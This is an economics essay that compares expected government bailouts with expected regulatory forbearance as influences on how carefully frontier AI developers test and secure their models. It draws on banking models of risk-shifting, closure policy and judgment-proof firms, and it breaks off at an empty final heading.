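# Expected Bailout and Expected Regulatory Forbearance: Which One Distorts an AI Developer's Safety Choices

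## Two ways a state can protect a firm

A state can shield a company from the results of its own risk-taking in two ways. It can pay losses or debts that the company cannot cover, which is a bailout. It can also leave the company alone when it has grounds to stop or limit what the company does, which bank regulators call forbearance. Both are old practices in industries such as banking. In 2025 and 2026 they became issues for frontier AI developers ("developers" for short), the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that expects either kind of protection may take fewer precautions with systems that could do very great harm.

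Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else will probably bear part of the consequences. A cyclist who has insured a bicycle for its full value has less reason to carry a heavy lock. Suppose a savings bank lends its depositors' money to a speculative building scheme. If the scheme succeeds, the bank's owners keep the profit. If it fails, the owners lose only their own stake, and state deposit insurance repays the depositors, who therefore had little reason to ask where their money went. In *Overt and Covert Bailouts*, the law professor Cheryl Block (1992) wrote that American savings and loan institutions, or thrifts, had arguably seen the crisis of the 1980s coming and kept taking risks because they assumed the government would have to rescue them.

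Moral hazard can show up as less care or more activity. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, explains the distinction with driving in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Activity is how many miles someone drives, and care is how cautiously they drive each mile. For a developer, care includes how long it tests a model before release and how well it guards the model against theft. Activity is how many models it trains, how large they are, and how soon it trains them.

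### What each protection does

An expected bailout is the belief that the state would cover a firm's financial losses or debts if the firm could not. Expected forbearance is the belief that the state would not use its power to restrain a firm even when it had grounds to. Restraint here means any order that stops or limits what a firm does, such as halting a training run, blocking a release, withdrawing a licence or closing the firm.

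A bailout protects a firm from insolvency, and the state pays after the loss, even if it promised the money years earlier. Forbearance spares a firm from a regulator's order, and the state usually decides whether to grant it while the worst harm is still only a possibility. That decision typically follows a warning incident, a visible failure short of catastrophe after which an authority could restrain the firm. If the authority does not act, the firm can continue the practice that caused the incident.

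Bailouts and forbearance also differ in who benefits. Politicians tend to justify bailouts by pointing to workers, customers or depositors, but Block notes that managers and investors often gain indirectly, because they shed a risk they accepted when they joined or invested in the firm. However, a state can design a bailout so that lenders are repaid while shareholders lose everything and managers lose their jobs. Forbearance is hard to design that way, because an unrestrained firm normally keeps the same owners and managers, who also decide how much care to take.

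The cost of a bailout appears in the public accounts, though it is sometimes surprisingly small, and the government can even make a profit. In 1979 Congress authorised guarantees on up to $1.5 billion of loans to the carmaker Chrysler. Chrysler repaid the $1.2 billion it had borrowed under them years early, and the Treasury made $311.1 million by selling its warrants, which were rights to buy Chrysler stock at $13 a share. Block still counts this as a bailout, because the government took a risk that commercial lenders had refused, even though it happened to pay off. Rescuing the thrifts, by contrast, cost an estimated $335–370 billion through 1999, according to a figure she cites from the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress.

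Forbearance needs no appropriation. The first to lose are those who suffer the harm that a restraint would have prevented, and no budget records their loss. Block's *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout* (2010) called for budget accounting of help that firms receive through tax and regulation, which suggests that such help easily escapes notice. Forbearance may not even require a decision. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards, the rules on how much of their owners' money banks must hold against losses. In about half, the regulatory process neither improved the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying causes. The regulators had wide discretion to take enforcement action but preferred to work informally with the banks.

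A firm can expect one protection without the other, which gives four positions:

- A firm that expects neither has to reckon with bankruptcy after a costly accident and with a closure order after a narrow escape. A restaurant is in this position.
- A firm that expects only a bailout can borrow cheaply, because its lenders feel safe, but an inspector can still close its plant. Chrysler came close to this. It lobbied for special relief from environmental deadlines as well as for money, and got the money (some relief for the whole car industry followed later).
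- A firm that expects only forbearance can go bankrupt like any other, but while it has cash nobody will stop it. Imagine a developer whose models the armed forces depend on, with rivals ready to buy its data centres and hire its staff. The government could let the investors lose everything and still be very reluctant to halt the work.
- A firm that expects both fears neither its creditors nor its regulator. Many thrifts of the 1980s had reason to feel this way: federal insurance stood behind their deposits, and regulators in banking crises, as Hundtofte (2017), in *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?*, observes, often relax their requirements and refrain from closing troubled banks.

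Bailout and forbearance overlap in banking, so banks are a slightly misleading guide to AI. Regulators usually close a bank because it is short of capital, so a regulator who leaves a failing bank open also postpones, and perhaps increases, the deposit insurer's bill. In AI the two protections can be entirely separate, because a developer with plenty of money may be running a dangerous training programme.

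### Why promises do not remove the expectations

The state could try to remedy this by announcing that it will neither rescue firms nor go easy on them, but such announcements are time-inconsistent. The threat is the state's best choice beforehand, but carrying it out is no longer the best choice once a firm fails or breaks a rule.

The idea goes back to Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and their best-known illustration is a flood plain. Suppose society does best if nobody builds houses there, but once houses exist, it does best to protect them with dams and levees. Rational people would live elsewhere if they were sure the government would never build the dams. But they can foresee that it will want to protect the houses once they exist. So they build, and the army's engineers then build the dams, even though neither the residents nor the government are being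 short-sighted.

The mathematics locates the problem exactly. Write *x*₁ for what firms do today, *x*₂ for what they do tomorrow, *π*₂ for tomorrow's policy and *S* for the welfare of society. *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the functions that describe how firms' choices respond to policy and, in the case of *X*₂, to their own earlier choices. Seen from today, the best policy for tomorrow satisfies

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0$$

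A policymaker who waits until tomorrow to decide looks only at the first two terms, because *x*₁ has already happened by then. This leaves out the last product, which is the effect of expected policy on today's choices multiplied by how much those choices matter to society. Waiting gives the best result only if that product is zero, either because firms ignore future policy or because their early choices make no difference to anyone else. Neither assumption is safe for a large bank, or for a developer deciding how carefully to test a model.

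Bailouts are the familiar application. When he signed the financial reform law of 2010, President Obama promised that Americans would never again pay for Wall Street's mistakes, a promise that *A Framework for Bailout Regulation* (2016) quotes. The economics blog Money and Banking explains in *Time Consistency* that banks discount such pledges because policymakers will break any promise if the alternative is a collapse of the financial system, and legislators will change any statute that stands in the way. Congress passed a new rescue programme under that kind of pressure in 2008. Block also thought in 2010 that further interventions were inevitable if circumstances became dire enough.

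Restraint has the same weakness. *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation* points out that a sanction hurts the regulator as well as the bank, so the regulator may be unwilling to enforce its own rules in a crisis. A government might be similarly reluctant to halt an AI developer after a warning incident. Threatening a halt beforehand is an easy way to encourage care. But after an incident that everybody survived, carrying out the threat would leave customers without a service, impose losses on investors and perhaps give a foreign competitor a lead.

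A threat to halt a dangerous firm is, however, more credible than a threat to refuse a bailout. Refusing a bailout mostly discourages future firms from taking risks; it does little about the current crisis and may well deepen it. Halting a dangerous firm immediately lowers the chance of another, worse accident, so an authority that believes in the danger has a present reason to carry out its threat. That reason may not be enough. Bank regulators had a present reason too, because economists had long argued that prompt closure keeps losses down, but Congress still concluded that it had to force them to act. The Cleveland Fed's Economic Commentary (1992) describes the resulting 1991 law, which requires regulators to step in earlier and to close nonviable institutions promptly.

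A government that cannot commit itself may still be able to curb moral hazard. *Let the Worst One Fail* models a state that cannot credibly refuse to put money into the banking system but can choose which banks get it. The state supports the best performers and winds up the worst, so each bank has a reason not to come last. A government could presumably apply forbearance in the same way and halt only the least careful developer. That threat is credible only if the other developers can take over at least part of the halted firm's work, but frontier AI has only a handful of firms.

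### Sorting the borderline cases

Block's 1992 article, the standard attempt to classify state rescues, divides them differently, into overt and covert bailouts. She defines a bailout as government help designed to keep an enterprise in financial distress from failing. Overt bailouts provide explicit help through direct assistance, loans or loan guarantees. Covert bailouts help the firm less visibly, through measures such as tax breaks, protection from imports and relief from burdensome regulation. In 1981, for example, Congress gave the steel industry extra time to comply with clean air rules because the industry was in economic trouble. In 1983 the Reagan administration raised tariffs on motorcycles with engines above 700 cubic centimetres. The proclamation named no company, but Harley-Davidson was the only American firm making such engines.

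She wanted to subject hidden help to the same scrutiny as open help, and for that purpose it makes sense to put looser rules and cheap loans in one category. Commentators now apply this category to AI. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, an opinion piece in The Nation, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) describe a bill to speed up energy and data-centre projects as a covert bailout. They list it alongside federal contracts, limits on liability for cyber incidents, and an exemption that makes some data-centre debt easier to package and sell to investors. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says dominant AI companies seek public investment and the rollback of regulation together.

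Treating both protections as bailouts hides too much for a question about safety. Block's definition depends on financial distress, and it counts relief from regulation as a bailout because the relief saves a struggling firm money. But a developer that escapes restraint after a warning incident may be in excellent financial health. A draft resolution that House Democrats prepared in October 2026 leaves the same gap. According to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, it would have Congress refuse both "additional funds" and "exceptional regulatory support", but only to companies and financial institutions facing insolvency or collapse because of stress in the AI market. It would not cover leniency towards a solvent and dangerous developer.

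A better test is whether a measure changes who pays or whether anyone can stop the firm. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited total damages from a nuclear accident to $560 million, of which private insurers covered $60 million and the federal government up to $500 million. Victims effectively bore anything beyond that. Block calls the cap a prospective bailout. It changed who paid but left the state's power to shut a reactor intact, so it is financial protection, as is a cap on a developer's liability for hacks. Tax breaks and tariffs are also financial protection, and so is the exemption for data-centre debt, because the regulation it loosens governs how debt is packaged and sold. An exemption from safety testing before release is forbearance, even if it also saves the developer money. Faster permits for data centres are neither, because they encourage an activity. Block would class them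 as an incentive subsidy if a healthy firm could get them as easily as a failing one.

A state shareholding can lead to either form of protection. A treasury that owns part of a developer has a reason to put in more money when the company falters, and the government has a reason not to issue an order that would cut the value of its own shares. But state ownership does not always encourage risk. *Too Many to Fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2004) argues that partly nationalising rescued banks may reduce the systemic risk that rescues create. The effect in each case depends on which form of protection the shareholding leads the company's managers and lenders to expect.

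### The question, and why belief settles it

It is unclear which weakens a frontier AI developer's care more, the expectation that the state would pay or the expectation that it would not intervene. Nobody has directly measured either effect in developers.

Expectations matter because a developer decides how long to test a model months or years before anyone learns whether the state will pay or intervene, so it has to act on a guess. Kydland and Prescott stress that the guess need not be accurate to have an effect; people need only some idea of how policymakers will respond. Firms are therefore careless when they expect a rescue and careful while they fear a refusal, whatever the government would actually do.

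Lenders' expectations of a bailout also matter. Block cites a 1991 GAO report on Fannie Mae, the mortgage company that Congress created, and similar enterprises. Their creditors behaved like insured depositors, even though the government had no legal duty to protect them. OpenAI's finance chief floated a federal "backstop" before the White House ruled out a bailout. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that the company gains more from seeming too big to fail than from an actual rescue, because that impression reassures investors and makes the government wary of withdrawing its support. If he is right, a developer can profit for years from the expectation of a bailout, even if none ever happens.

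## What models of banks predict

Most of the theory about how firms respond to expected protection comes from banking. Economists have built small models in which one or two banks choose between two loans, foreseeing how a regulator will behave.

### Risk-shifting

The models start from what economists call risk-shifting. Owners who can lose no more than their stake are tempted to speculate, as the owners of the savings bank described earlier were.

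Suppose a bank takes in $100 from depositors and promises to return the same amount after a year. The owners have put in no money of their own. They can make a safe loan, which pays back $105 for certain, or a risky one, which pays back $130 with a probability of 60% and otherwise nothing. The risky loan is a bad investment because it returns only $78 on average. But the owners keep $5 from the safe loan, while from the risky one they keep $30 if it succeeds and owe nothing if it fails, an average of $18. They therefore prefer the risky loan.

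Attentive depositors would prevent this. A depositor who expected the bank to gamble would want a promise of about $167, because a 60% chance of $167 is worth $100, but the bank can never pay more than $130. So depositors would stay away unless they were sure the bank would make the safe loan. With a state guarantee, they no longer need that assurance. On average, the owners then gain $13 by gambling, while the guarantor loses $40. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, concluded that fixed-rate deposit insurance, which costs a bank the same however much risk it takes, is not viable without regulation.

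### What the owners stand to lose

The example covers only one year, but owners usually hope to stay in business longer. Continuation value is what they lose if the bank is no longer allowed to operate. Banking economists call it charter value because, as Palia and Porter explain, a bank's charter lets it into a market that legislation protects from competition. Efficiency and customer relationships also add to charter value.

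Write *V* for this value, *r* for the profit on the safe loan, *ρ* for the profit on the risky loan if it succeeds, and *p* for the probability that it does. A bank that fails loses *V*. The owners choose the safe loan if *r* + *V* is greater than *p*(*ρ* + *V*), which means

$$V>\frac{p\rho-r}{1-p}$$

With the numbers above, the threshold is $32.50. Owners whose future business is worth $50 make the safe loan despite the guarantee, and owners whose future business is worth $20 gamble.

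Keeley used this reasoning to explain why American deposit insurance seemed to work remarkably well for most of its first fifty years, with serious problems appearing only in the early 1980s. The insurance had encouraged banks to take risks all along, so it could hardly explain the timing by itself. Keeley hypothesized that growing competition had eroded charter values, and that banks with less to lose then chose riskier assets and held less capital.

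The same bank can also change its behaviour as its fortunes change. Park and Peristiani, in *Are Bank Shareholders Enemies of Regulators*, describe a critical level of risk. For a safe bank with a large charter value, the prospect of losing that value outweighs what the owners could gain at the deposit insurer's expense, but past the critical level the possible gain matters more. This makes a weak bank an especially bad candidate for leniency, because its owners have little left to protect.

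### When an expected rescue makes a bank more careful

Cordella and Levy Yeyati (2003), in *Bank bailouts*, argued that an expected bailout need not increase a bank's risk-taking. If the owners keep their bank after a rescue, expecting one makes them less afraid of failure, which is the familiar moral hazard. But it also makes the bank more valuable, because a bank that is likely to survive bad years will earn profits for longer. This increase in value, which they called the value effect, gives the owners more to lose.

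Which effect is stronger depends on what triggers the rescue. In an example with the same two loans, the bank also faces a 10% chance each year of a recession that ruins it however careful it has been. The owners value a dollar next year at 90 cents today. They make the safe loan if losing the bank through their own bad loan would cost them more than $32.50 in today's money.

| Whom the state rescues | Value today of owning the bank next year | What the owners lose if their own loan fails | Loan they choose |
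|---|---|---|---|
| No bank | $28.40 | $28.40 | Risky |
| Banks ruined by a recession | $40.50 | $40.50 | Safe |
| Any failed bank | $145.80 | Nothing | Risky |

A rescue available only in recessions raises the value of the bank and leaves the penalty for a bad loan in place, so the owners become careful. A rescue from any failure makes the bank far more valuable, but the owners can no longer lose it. Even an uncertain rescue, if it is equally likely whatever caused the failure, makes the owners less likely to lose the bank, and in this set-up the rise in the bank's value never quite makes up for that.

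The value effect was proposed for the recession case. In the working paper that preceded the article, Levy Yeyati and Cordella (1999) modeled a central bank that announces its rescue policy beforehand, commits to it, and ties it to events such as an adverse macroeconomic shock. Under those conditions, the value effect outweighed moral hazard. The conditions are demanding because the central bank must keep its word and be able to tell misfortune from carelessness.

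Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez later found that if banks can choose how much of their funding comes from their owners, public guarantees always lead them to borrow more and take more risk. The balance between moral hazard and the gain in value then depends partly on how much borrowing the rules allow, on banks' lending margins, and on how far the interests of those who run the bank diverge from those of its funders.

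Rescues can also encourage care. A bank that expects other banks' failures to bring it down has little reason to lend carefully. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014) showed in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* that a bailout that shields banks from such contagion can restore that reason. The effect is stronger when contagion is a serious risk and when the rescued bank's own people gain little from the rescue. They therefore thought it might be better to make bailouts less generous to the rescued than to make them harder to carry out.

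### Banks that fail together

A recession is a good trigger for a rescue only if banks cannot cause the crisis themselves. Acharya and Yorulmazer showed how banks might cause one by all taking the same risks.

In one model, two banks each choose one of two industries to lend to. If one bank fails, the other can buy it and run it well. If both fail, no healthy bank is left to buy them, and outsiders would make poorer use of their assets. The regulator can either sell the banks to outsiders or keep them open with public money. It keeps them open if that costs less than the value lost by selling to outsiders.

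Suppose each bank's loans fail with a probability of 20%. If two banks lend to unrelated industries, both fail only 4% of the time, and when one fails there is a 20% chance that the other has failed too. If they lend to the same industry and their loans succeed or fail together, both fail 20% of the time, and neither ever fails alone. Lending to the same industry as its rival therefore makes a bank's rescue probable, rather than just possible, if it fails. In exchange, the bank gives up the 16% chance of surviving alone and buying its rival cheaply, so it herds when the expected rescue is worth more than that chance. Herding makes joint failure more likely even if neither bank makes riskier loans.

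The regulator could discourage herding by taking so large a share of any rescued bank that its owners gained almost nothing. But Acharya and Yorulmazer argue that owners left with a small share may neglect the bank's profits and pursue private benefits, for example through fraud, until the bank is worth less open than closed. If that danger is great enough, only a threat to liquidate both banks would deter herding, and the regulator would not want to carry out that threat.

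In this model, small banks have a stronger incentive to imitate than big banks do. A big bank can buy a failed small one, so it gains by being different, and its rescue does not depend on what happens to the small bank. The small bank can seldom buy the big one and gets more help if they fail together, so it imitates the big bank.

Chari and Kehoe (2013), in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, derive the commitment problem differently. In their model, costly bankruptcies motivate managers to do their jobs well. A benevolent government that could bind itself would stay out of private contracts, but staying out is time-inconsistent.

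### A regulator that leaves the bank open

In all these cases the bank has already failed, and the regulator has to decide what to do with it. Mailath and Mester (1994), in *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure*, studied the earlier decision of whether to close a bank that is taking risks but has not yet failed.

The lecture slides *Economics of Banking* (2023) present a two-round model. In each round, the bank takes a new deposit and makes a safe or a risky loan. The regulator sees the first choice before anyone knows whether the loan will pay off, and either closes the bank or lets it continue. The regulator must always cover the depositors' losses, and it also bears a cost *C* if it orders the bank to close or the bank fails.

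The regulator is not punishing the bank for its first loan. That loan may fail whether the bank stays open or not, so the regulator compares only the costs that lie ahead. If it expects a risky loan in the second round, and measures all sums as fractions of one deposit, it closes the bank after a risky first loan if

$$C<\frac{(1-p)(1-2p\rho)}{p^2}$$

and after a safe first loan if

$$C<\frac{(1-p)(1-r)}{p}$$

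For the loans in the earlier example, these limits are about $71 and $63 for each $100 of deposits. The bank can work them out too:

- If closure costs more than $71, the regulator always leaves the bank open. The bank makes two risky loans and expects $21.60.
- If closure costs between $63 and $71, the regulator closes the bank after a risky loan but not after a safe one. Gambling at once would earn $18, while starting safely and gambling later earns $21, so the bank starts safely.
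- If closure costs less than $63, the regulator closes the bank even after a safe loan, because it foresees a gamble in the next round. Good behaviour earns the bank only $5 and a closure order, so it gambles at once.

The threat of closure therefore improves the bank's behaviour only when the cost of closure falls within a narrow range. If the cost is too high, the threat is not credible, and if it is too low, the bank gains nothing by being careful. The width of the range depends on the numbers used, but the example shows that a regulator's constant readiness to close a bank is not enough to make the bank careful, because closure has to depend on what the bank does.

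A bank can also exploit the regulator's concern with the future. If the risky loan has only a 55% chance of success, the bank would rather gamble once than twice, so it can make the risky loan in the first round and the safe loan in the second. The regulator knows this and will leave the bank open even if closure costs nothing, because the profit on the safe loan would help to cover the losses if the risky loan failed.

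A regulator that could commit to a rule in advance would act differently. The slides also present a model by Dewatripont and Tirole in which a manager's effort affects both early loan repayments and the outlook for later ones. To encourage effort, the best rule is to be lenient after good early repayments and to step in after poor ones, even in some cases where the bank's prospects justify leaving it alone. A regulator that considers only the bank's prospects when it has to decide will want to break that rule.

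If forbearance is unavoidable, the state can require owners to risk more of their own money. *Is the International Convergence of Capital Adequacy Regulation Desirable?* (Acharya, 2003) found that banks choose to hold less capital when they expect leniency, although that is when society needs them to hold more. The best minimum capital requirement therefore rises with forbearance. Acharya also warned against a common capital rule for countries with different closure policies, because banks in the lenient country gain an advantage over their foreign competitors and the stricter country may then copy that leniency.

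*An Analysis of Closure Policy under Alternative Regulatory Structures* describes a model in which higher capital requirements restrain risk-shifting but also make banks abandon some projects that would have benefited society.

### Regulators with interests of their own

The regulator in Mailath and Mester's model is reluctant to close a bank because doing so is expensive. Other models explain forbearance by what the official in charge stands to lose. According to *Role of relative performance in bank closure decisions*, Boot and Thakor's 1993 work treats forbearance as a principal-agent problem, in which the regulator is supposed to act for taxpayers but has interests of its own.

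In Boot and Thakor's model, the regulator knows more than the public about its own ability to tell good banks from bad. Closing a bank suggests that the regulator supervised it badly, so officials worried about their careers have a reason to delay. Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, point out that this motive is purely selfish, so forbearance is never the best policy in that model. A bank that understands the motive can expect leniency even when closing it would cost little.

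An honest regulator may also choose badly if it bears only part of the cost. *Economics of Banking* illustrates this with a model by Repullo. For example, a bank might have $100 of deposits and assets that would sell for $80 today. If it continues, it will either earn $130 or fail completely, and closure at any time costs a further $20. Keeping the bank open is best for society if its chance of success is above 53%. A deposit insurer that bears half the closure cost would close it if that chance were below 73%, because the insurer pays for failure and gets none of the profit. A central bank that also bears half the closure cost would keep the bank open at any chance above 33% if doing so required a loan of only $5. If the loan had to be $30, the central bank would be stricter than the insurer. Repullo concluded that who has the power to close a bank should depend on how much money depositors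 are withdrawing.

A regulator's budget can also lead it to use forbearance as a substitute for a bailout. In Shapiro and Skeie's *Information Management by Bank Regulators* (2012), a regulator privately knows that a bank would fail in a downturn, and can put in capital, liquidate the bank or do nothing. A regulator that can raise money cheaply puts in capital. One that cannot afford to do so leaves the bank alone and hopes that depositors do not notice, or liquidates it if they already think badly of banks. A regulator with costs in between also prefers to hide the problem, but puts in capital if it has to.

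Depositors and banks watch these decisions for clues about how much money the regulator has. Shapiro and Skeie found that a well-funded regulator may want to look poor, because banks that doubt its ability to rescue them take fewer risks. Unusually, their model treats bailout and forbearance separately. In *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation*, for example, forbearance is a capital injection and leads to too much borrowing. A model that combines the two protections cannot show which does more damage.

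### The case for leniency

Some economists think forbearance can be good policy. Morrison and White note that ordinary depositors cannot judge a bank and rely on the regulator to keep out unsound ones. When the regulator closes a bank, depositors learn that it had let in an unsound one. They may then withdraw money from other banks under the same regulator, even if those banks have made different loans and owe the failed bank nothing. A regulator that quietly leaves the weak bank open wastes some resources on it but may save the others.

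In this model, forbearance is justified only for regulators of middling reputation. If the public trusts the regulator highly, the banking system will survive news of a bank's failure, so the regulator has no need to hide it. If the regulator is very poor at its job, the banks it has approved are not worth saving. People are also less willing to deposit money if they expect the regulator to hide failures.

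Morrison and White think the British experience of the financial crisis fits their model. Depositors ran on Northern Rock when the Bank of England publicly announced emergency funding for it, but not on HBOS and RBS, two larger banks that received secret loans. The comparison is suggestive, though the three banks also differed in other ways. The argument also depends on a regulator that the public can trust to act for everyone's benefit. Outsiders can't distinguish secret forbearance by such a regulator from the self-protection that Boot and Thakor described.

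Schilling (2017), in *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution*, made a different case for delay. In her model, the regulator announces how many withdrawals it will tolerate before it freezes the bank and takes over the remaining assets. A longer delay encourages depositors to run, because early withdrawers can take more and leave less for those who stay. But depositors also fear the takeover, because the regulator either sells the assets at a loss or may manage them less skilfully than the bank. If it promises to step in very early, they rush to withdraw before it does.

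The probability of a run therefore falls as the regulator becomes more patient, then rises again once the regulator is too patient. Intervening very early can leave a bank less stable than promising never to intervene. This result holds as long as deposit insurance is only partial, as it was in the United States in 2016, when it covered about 59% of domestic deposits. However, Schilling takes the bank's investments as given and sets moral hazard aside, so her model shows how delay can calm depositors but not whether owners who expect the delay make worse loans. Delay could have both effects, and a regulator would have to weigh one against the other.

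### Losses that money can repair

All these models measure the damage in money. In the worst case of the two-round example, both loans fail, and the regulator must pay depositors $200 and cover the cost of closure. The depositors then have their savings back. Money could also fully compensate uninsured depositors for their losses. When a bank closes, another bank or an outside investor buys its loans, and the creditors share the proceeds.

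*Role of relative performance in bank closure decisions* mentions a group of models that explain forbearance by the irreversibility of closure. A regulator that is unsure about a bank can close it next month if the news is bad, but cannot easily reopen a bank it has broken up and sold. Waiting for more information therefore has some value, provided that money can repair any damage done in the meantime.

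## Harms that cannot be undone or paid for

In frontier AI, unlike in banking, the harm may be irreversible. A developer can resume a training run that the government halted, but nobody can reverse mass death or a lasting loss of the ability to correct or switch off AI systems. No payment could make up for such harms either, which limits what a developer has to fear from the courts and therefore what a bailout can spare it.

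### A penalty no larger than the firm

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) explained how this weakens the incentive to take care. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that costs others $100,000 the same as one that costs them $30,000, because he loses $30,000 either way. Shavell also imagined an electricity company with $100 million in assets planning a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The company may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on running it safely.

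In his model, a firm can make an accident less likely by taking more care. Write *x* for the cost of that care, *p*(*x*) for the probability of an accident, *ℓ* for the harm and *y* for the firm's assets. Society does best if the firm minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*ℓ*. But the firm cannot lose more than *y*. If it must pay for every accident it causes, and cares only about its average gain or loss, it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. The two best levels of care satisfy

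$$-p'(x)\,\ell=1\ \text{ (society)}\qquad\qquad -p'(x)\,y=1\ \text{ (the firm)}$$

The firm stops adding precautions when another dollar spent on them would reduce its own expected losses by only a dollar. If *y* is smaller than *ℓ*, it stops too early.

A developer worth $500 billion can lose at most that amount in a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage. A precaution that lowers the probability of the catastrophe by one percentage point is therefore worth $100 billion to society but only $5 billion to the developer, which would refuse to spend $20 billion on it. Shavell proved that firms take less care when they have fewer assets, and that a firm with few enough assets takes none. A developer whose mistake would leave no working courts is in the same position as that firm, however rich it is, because nobody would collect damages from it.

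Harm on this scale has precedents outside AI. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina cost $125 billion and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and argues that no AI company could cover the damage from a sufficiently bad event. He equates judgment-proofness with moral hazard, with the public bearing the cost. A developer's owners and staff would suffer in a global catastrophe like everyone else, which gives them a reason to be careful that does not depend on damages and that neither a bailout nor forbearance removes.

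### How much deterrence a bailout removes

A bailout can only remove a penalty the owners would otherwise have paid. Suppose the state fully rescues the $500 billion developer whenever damages threaten to ruin it, but leaves it to pay damages it can easily afford.

| Harm | Owners pay without a bailout | Most that a bailout can remove | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | Nothing | 0% |
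| $400 billion | $400 billion | $400 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $500 billion | $500 billion | 5% |
| So great that no court survives | Nothing | Nothing | 0% |

An expected bailout distorts a developer's safety choices most when the harm is large enough to ruin the developer but small enough for the government to cover. If no court would survive to award damages, the developer faces no financial deterrent for a bailout to remove. There would probably be no bailout either, because governments are themselves judgment-proof against existential risks, as Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*.

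The $10 trillion case is less clear. The bailout removes only 5% of the deterrence that society would want, but that 5% is the developer's whole financial reason for care. It may be enough to justify some cheap and useful precautions, and it can even be enough for full precautions under a negligence rule. Strict liability makes a firm pay for any accident it causes, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it took less than due care. Shavell found that a firm with limited assets therefore has a stronger incentive to take care under a negligence rule.

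Suppose precautions costing $47 billion would cut the probability of the catastrophe from 10% to 1%. Without them, the developer expects to lose $50 billion in damages. Under strict liability, it would still expect to lose $5 billion in damages after taking the precautions, for a total of $52 billion, so it doesn't take them. Under a negligence rule, the precautions free it from liability, and it takes them because $47 billion is less than $50 billion. But if it expects the state to cover even a tenth of its loss, the $50 billion falls to $45 billion and it no longer takes them. An expected bailout is harmless only if nobody would ever collect the damages. If courts would still function, even a small bailout can change the developer's decision.

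### Fear of falling behind

Trout revisited judgment-proofness in his 2025 paper and concluded, to his surprise, that it was not the industry's main problem. He tested it against a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much. Many startups probably could not, although he thought Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money. His company figures date from mid-2025, and the leading startups have grown a great deal since, so his conclusion is probably safer now for a liability of that size, but it does not extend to a harm 500 times larger.

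Trout thinks the race for market share distorts care more. He draws on a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a firm can fail because of an accident or because it earns too little. A firm that mainly fears an accident may take more care than society needs, but one that mainly fears low profits takes less care than its limited assets alone would lead it to take, because spending on safety makes commercial failure more likely. Trout puts most AI startups in the second group because they lose money, depend on investors who expect fast growth, and worry more about being overtaken than about a rare disaster.

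If that is right, a startup that skimps on testing for fear of running out of cash might even test a little longer when it expects the state to bail it out. But money would not help a developer that is afraid of coming second, and it might spend the money on going faster. An order to halt would directly make a developer lose its place in the race.

### Stopping the activity before the harm

Restraining a developer does two things that making it pay for a catastrophe cannot. The threat of restraint deters even if nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe, because the authority can act after a warning incident, while the developer still has assets and a future to lose. Restraint also interrupts the dangerous activity, which can prevent the harm even if the threat deterred no one.

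Interruption matters most when a developer is sincerely mistaken. Trout imagines an idealistic founder who is happy to run at a loss, believes he has solved the problem of aligning superhuman AI with human values, and dismisses the few outsiders who can see what he is doing. Damages would not deter him because he does not expect to cause harm, but an order to stop would still work if the authority could enforce it. Trout points out that the more such founders there are, the more likely one of them is to make a catastrophic error.

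When a government forbears from enforcing its safety rules, it gives up the chance both to deter unsafe conduct and to stop it once it has begun. It can bail out a developer without giving up either, since it can pay the company's debts and still halt its training run.

Whether a society should rely on restraint at all is an old question in law and economics. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that decide between damages after an accident and safety rules before it:

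- *Knowledge.* If the firm understands the risk better than the authority does, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the firm. Developers usually do know more about their models than officials do.
- *Ability to pay.* If the harm could exceed the firm's assets, liability deters too little. This favours rules for any AI catastrophe in the trillions.
- *The chance of escaping a lawsuit.* Victims may be unable to trace a harm to one company's model, and after the worst catastrophes nobody may be left to sue. This also favours rules.
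- *Administrative costs.* Courts have to act only when something has gone wrong, whereas inspectors have to check everyone. Shavell (2012) showed in a simple model that waiting for harm makes a negligence rule cheaper to enforce than regulation.

Waiting to intervene until harm occurs saves nothing of value if the first harm cannot be undone or paid for. In the working paper that preceded his 1984 article, Shavell (1983) concluded that activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment ought to be directly constrained in important ways.

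The regulator's ignorance is still a serious drawback. Friedman gives the example of a rule that requires safety audits only for models above a certain size, which could become obsolete if new designs reach dangerous capabilities at a smaller scale. Forbearance does society little harm if the regulator would have halted the wrong projects anyway. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* found that regulation fails because the authority knows too little, and liability fails because firms may escape suit or be unable to pay, so using both is generally better than relying on one.

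### The value of waiting

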